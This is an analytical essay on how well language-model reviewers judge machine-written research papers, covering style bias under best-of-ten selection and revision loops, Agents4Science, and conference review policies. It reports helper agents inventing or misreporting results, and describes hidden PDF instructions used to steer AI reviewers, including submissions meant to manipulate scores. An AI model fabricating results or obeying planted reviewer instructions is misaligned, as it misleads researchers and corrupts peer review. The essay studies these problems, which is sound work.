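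In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an agent revises a paper up to five times, mostly in response to fresh machine reviews, and the system scores every version. The agent sees the comments but not the reviews and scores reserved for evaluation.

### Validation on human papers

These teams checked their reviewers against real conference decisions or ratings. The table shows the results for the two versions of The AI Scientist. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

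| Reviewer | Test papers | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-4o (2024 version) | ICLR 2022 | 65% | 31% | 39% |
| o4-mini (2026 version) | ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| o4-mini (2026 version) | ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The machine reviewers match the human committee on balanced accuracy, although the human figure comes from a different conference. But the two make different mistakes. The o4-mini reviewer accepted about half of the rejected ICLR 2025 papers it reviewed, three times the human rate.

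Accepting weak papers is the worse mistake when screening for a system that produces many of them. If 10 of every 100 papers deserve acceptance, a reviewer with o4-mini's error rates would accept about 8 of those 10 and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of accepted papers would deserve it. With the human committee's error rates, the figure would be 24%.

*AI-Researcher* (2025) ran a similar test of its reviewer on 32 pairs of ICLR papers, each with one accepted and one rejected paper. Six models picked the accepted paper in 66% to 91% of pairs, and five did so in more than 81%. With so few pairs, a model that got 26 right could have a true accuracy from about 64% to 93%. *AppliedScientist* also tested its reviewer, comparing its scores with human ratings on 650 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026.

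People wrote nearly all of these papers, as in the test of Li and colleagues' simulated conference. ICLR 2022 took place before ChatGPT existed, and Sharma and colleagues' detector classed few ICLR 2025 papers as machine-assisted. A bonus for machine-written text doesn't change a reviewer's scores for human-written papers, so a reviewer with a large bonus and one with none could get identical results.

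The tests also don't show whether the reviewer catches the errors that these systems tend to make. Lu and colleagues examined one machine-drafted paper in detail. It listed the wrong graphics processors, and it described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement on a measure where lower is better. One layer of its network did not work as described. The automated reviewer gave the paper a 5 and rejected it. The review raised several valid concerns but only partly identified the deeper problems.

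The missing tests also affect the claim that newer models write better papers. If the reviewer gave every machine-written paper the same bonus, the bonus would cancel out when comparing two generations of models. But if newer models write in a style that the reviewer scores higher, some of the increase in scores comes from style. Human ratings of papers from each generation would show how much of the increase is due to style.

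### Choosing the best of ten papers

Suppose a system writes ten papers and keeps the one its AI reviewer scores highest. If the reviewer adds the same bonus to every machine-written paper, the system will still keep the same paper.

The same constant bonus matters at a fixed acceptance threshold, where a small gap in scores can change many decisions, as it did in the simulated conference. It also matters when machine-written papers compete with human ones, because only the machine-written papers get it.

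A bonus that varies with style changes the ranking too. Some machine-written papers use more of the phrasing that the reviewer rewards, so their bonus is larger:

score = quality + style bonus + noise

Suppose a paper's score is the sum of its quality, a style bonus and noise, which are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 1, 1 and 2. The score has a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2. The highest-scoring of ten papers will then score, on average, 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.08 points, above the mean.

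Its quality rises much less:

expected gain in quality = 1.54 × variance of quality / standard deviation of score = 1.54 × 1 / 2 = 0.77

The same formula gives 0.77 points for the style bonus and 1.54 for noise, so only a quarter of the increase in score comes from better quality. Without the style bonus, the standard deviation would be √3, or 1.73, and the gain in quality would be 0.89. With a perfect reviewer, it would be 1.54.

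In this example, noise harms the screening more than the style bonus does. Averaging several reviews reduces the noise but not a style bonus they share. The next table assumes the noise is independent across reviews.

| Reviews averaged | Quality gain with style bonus | Quality gain without it | Loss from style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.30 | 0.31 |
| Very many | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |

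Averaging five reviews, as The AI Scientist does in a more elaborate form, still improves the choice of papers, but the style bonus then accounts for a larger share of the remaining error.

Because of regression to the mean, the winning score overstates how good the chosen paper is. If the same reviewer scores the paper again, the new score should be 1.54 points above average instead of 3.08. Half of that 1.54 still comes from the reviewer's taste for the paper's style, so a reviewer without that taste would score the paper only 0.77 points above average, which is its real advantage.

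These numbers depend on the assumption that style and quality are unrelated. The style bonus does less harm, and may even help, if better papers also tend to have the style the reviewer likes, but it does more harm if weak papers have more of that style.

### Repeated revision and training

Selection raises each part of the score in proportion to its variance. Ten different papers may differ considerably in quality, but ten revisions of one paper share the same idea and mostly the same experiments. The revisions differ mainly in wording, so most of the lasting gain in score comes from style.

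Suppose the variance in quality among revisions is only 0.1, while the other two variances stay at 1 and 2. Choosing the best of ten raises quality by about 0.09 points and the style bonus by 0.87. If the system then writes ten new revisions of the winner and repeats the process, after five rounds quality has risen by 0.44 points and the style bonus by 4.4. The style bonus accumulates because the style remains in the text, while the luck from each round disappears when the reviewer scores the paper again.

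This picture is simplified, because a paper's appeal can't grow without limit. In *Review Arcade*, ten rounds of cosmetic edits by a small model raised scores by only 0.2 standard deviations. A revision loop can also improve quality substantially if the agent runs new experiments. But the reviewer must reward the right changes, and *AppliedScientist* warns that otherwise a stronger agent will not make the loop reliable.

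Training a model against the reviewer's score affects more than revising a single paper does, because it changes the model that writes all later papers. Even their first drafts then have the style the reviewer rewards. Training also uses far more examples than a revision loop, so it is more likely to produce habits that raise scores without improving the research. As the papers become less like those used to validate the reviewer, the original accuracy figures become a less reliable guide to how it will perform.

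### Machine and human verdicts at Agents4Science

A few projects have collected machine and human judgments of the same machine-written work. The largest set of whole papers comes from Agents4Science 2025, the conference for AI-led research. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three models scored each one from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the machine reviews. The organizers used both kinds of review to accept 48 papers.

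| Reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The distances in the last column don't show whether a reviewer scored above or below the expert, but Gemini must have scored mostly above. It was by far the most generous reviewer, and it described a paper in which the human expert suspected selective reporting as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless." Gemini could not give more than 6, so if it nearly always scored higher than the expert, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. The machine average for each of these papers was at least 4.

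That gap of 0.7 points or more does not establish favoritism. The papers reached the experts because of their high machine scores, so some of those scores were high by luck, as in the best-of-ten example. The gap could also arise if the AI reviewers were lenient toward all papers. Human experts did not read the other 174 submissions, and the conference had no human-written papers for comparison.

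Here too, the organizers used human papers to tune the machine reviewers' prompt, adjusting it until machine scores followed human scores on papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose system submitted a paper to the conference, instead says that the examples came from ICLR 2024 and 2025. After this adjustment, GPT-5 was the harshest of the three machine reviewers, although in Fichtl and colleagues' test it had rated human papers 2.5 points higher than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale. A low average for machine-written papers is hard to reconcile with a very large bonus for machine writing, but these papers may have been weak.

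Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work had more human involvement. But the difference is only about four accepted papers, and a drop this large would happen by chance roughly one time in ten.

### Workshop papers and rejected research

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of their system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were machine-written but not which ones. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions. The team withdrew the successful paper as planned, and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

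This result provides little evidence about the automated reviewer, because people had chosen the papers. They filtered the output at each stage and checked that the ideas suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. Three papers are also too few to estimate a success rate.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained more detailed human judgments. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections, and criticized the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing.

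The agents' own reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished PDF, also never recommended acceptance. It mostly returned "weak reject", a milder verdict than the experts', but it raised many of the same problems. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Both research agents gave this verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

The two rejections do not validate the agents' reviewer. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, logs and other materials so that others could check the verdicts.

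The revisions show how a reviewer's correct comments can fail to improve a paper. The agents responded to serious criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. One of the experts called the final paper "dense and heavily hedged". The review had listed the most damaging problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

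### Thousands of scientists rate machine-written ideas

A much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026), tested automated judges on machine-written research ideas. It invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate such ideas. For each preprint, language models received the research puzzle and its background, but not the original hypotheses, and proposed new ones. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

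Three language-model judges rated the ideas on the same 1-to-9 scale. None of their ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any measure, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges bunched their ratings in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

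This test is closer to the missing validation than any test on ICLR papers, because language models wrote everything the judges rated. It suggests that a judge may choose poorly among machine-written ideas even if a constant bonus for machine writing cancels out. But an idea contains much less evidence than a paper, and scientists disagree about ideas too. The scientists also preferred ideas similar to their own, which an outside judge would have no reason to do. The judges rated no human-written ideas, so the test can't show whether they favored machine-written ones.

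Bao and colleagues then trained a small open model on the scientists' ratings. Given two ideas, it picked the one a scientist had rated higher 62% to 69% of the time in biology and 62% to 67% in social science. The best general-purpose models trained to predict human preferences were close to chance. In a separate set of conference reviews, two human reviewers agreed on the better of two papers 61% of the time, though that figure is for papers, not ideas, so it is only a rough comparison. The results suggest that training on human ratings of machine output can make an automated judge considerably better.

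### How conferences use machine reviews

Conferences have so far used machine reviews more cautiously than the AI scientist systems have. The labelled machine reviews of 22,977 AAAI papers in 2026 gave no score or recommendation, so no machine rating could raise a paper's average or push it over a threshold. Each review appeared alongside at least two human reviews and replaced none of them.

The text could still influence people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey said the machine review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Respondents rated the machine reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, especially finding technical errors, but also found them more likely to exaggerate minor issues. People who chose to answer may have had stronger opinions than those who did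 not. The survey also did not compare machine-written papers with human ones.

Leaving out the score also avoids the problem that language-model reviewers can be lenient toward all papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference itself accepted less than 25% of its submissions, although the share among these 137 may have differed. People wrote these manuscripts years before ChatGPT, so favoritism toward machine text cannot explain the result.

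ICML took a different approach in 2026 and let authors and reviewers choose between two policies. Policy A is the ban on language models that Kim, Deng and colleagues tested, and Policy B is the looser rule, which lets reviewers use a model to understand the paper and find related work. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, based this approach partly on a survey with 74 responses. About half the respondents said that as authors they would require Policy A.

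Under ICML's matching rules, a paper whose authors require Policy A gets only Policy A reviewers, while a paper that allows Policy B gets reviewers from both policies. Reviewers who may use language models therefore see only papers by authors who permit it. If those authors also use language models more in their own writing, machine-assisted reviews will be concentrated on machine-assisted papers, and any bonus for such papers will apply more often. The link between permitting machine-assisted reviews and writing with language models is plausible but unproven, because the authors' choice of policy concerns only reviewing.

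ICML planned to compensate for any systematic difference in scores between the randomly assigned groups, though their average ratings were almost equal. Subtracting an average difference would correct for general leniency but not for favoritism toward machine-assisted papers. It would not remove, for example, the extra 0.096 points that these papers gained in Sharma and colleagues' comparison of reviews of the same paper. To correct that, ICML would also need to know which papers were machine-assisted.

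The separation between the policies was also imperfect. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes hidden instructions in each PDF that told a language model to include two random phrases in its review. This method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A, and ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers. The method catches only careless copying, so the count is a lower limit on violations.

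In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. An author could also hide instructions asking for a high score. Two submissions to Agents4Science contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the reviewers, and the organizers' software caught them.

NeurIPS is running an experiment that could provide better evidence. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without a language model, with open-ended access to one, or with more structured guidance. If researchers also measured how much of each paper was machine-written, they could test whether access to a model raises scores more for machine-written papers.

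### What each safeguard fixes

The most direct safeguard is to calibrate the machine reviewer against human ratings. Researchers would have it score both human-written and machine-written papers, then compare its scores for papers that people had rated equally. A consistent difference between the two groups would be the bonus, which the system could subtract. If the remaining differences between machine and human scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, about 200 papers of each kind would be enough to estimate the bonus to within 0.2 points.

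The human readers should not know which papers are machine-written, and each paper needs several ratings, because noise in the human scores can create a false bonus. The 140 FARS papers with human reviews would be a start, although their reviewers knew that a machine had written them. A single calibration correction can remove a constant bonus, but not one that varies with style. Developers would also have to recalibrate whenever they changed the writing model, because a new model may write differently.

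Using a reviewer from another model family addresses self-preference and family preference. It helps most when the second reviewer scores only the final choice, after selection and revision are finished. In the best-of-ten example, the original reviewer, scoring the chosen paper again, would put it 1.54 points above average. A second reviewer that shared half of the first one's style bonus would put it about 1.15 points above average, closer to the real gain of 0.77.

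Using a reviewer from a different model family than the writer does not remove preferences that all language models share, and machine reviewers agree with one another more than with people. Such a reviewer may also be too lenient. *AppliedScientist* uses Stanford Reviewer only to score saved versions, which keeps it out of the revision loop. If this is the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, it also recommended accepting early drafts in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

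*AppliedScientist* hides the scores from the revising agent, which prevents the agent from trying changes until the score rises. But the agent still receives comments and can learn from them what the reviewer favors. If the reviewers that write the comments favor the same things as those that assign the scores, hiding the scores does little to stop the agent from tailoring the paper to those preferences.

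Checking code and results can catch invented findings that the manuscript alone does not reveal. A program can rerun the analysis, compare the paper's numbers with the experiment logs and look up the references. At Agents4Science, an automated search found a match for every reference in only about 44% of submissions. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, caught all five cases the researchers found in which a helper had invented or misreported results.

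These checks do not depend on how well the paper is written, so a bonus for style cannot affect them. But they do not measure whether the research was worth doing. The agents in that experiment supplied code to reproduce every result, and the experts still rejected both papers.
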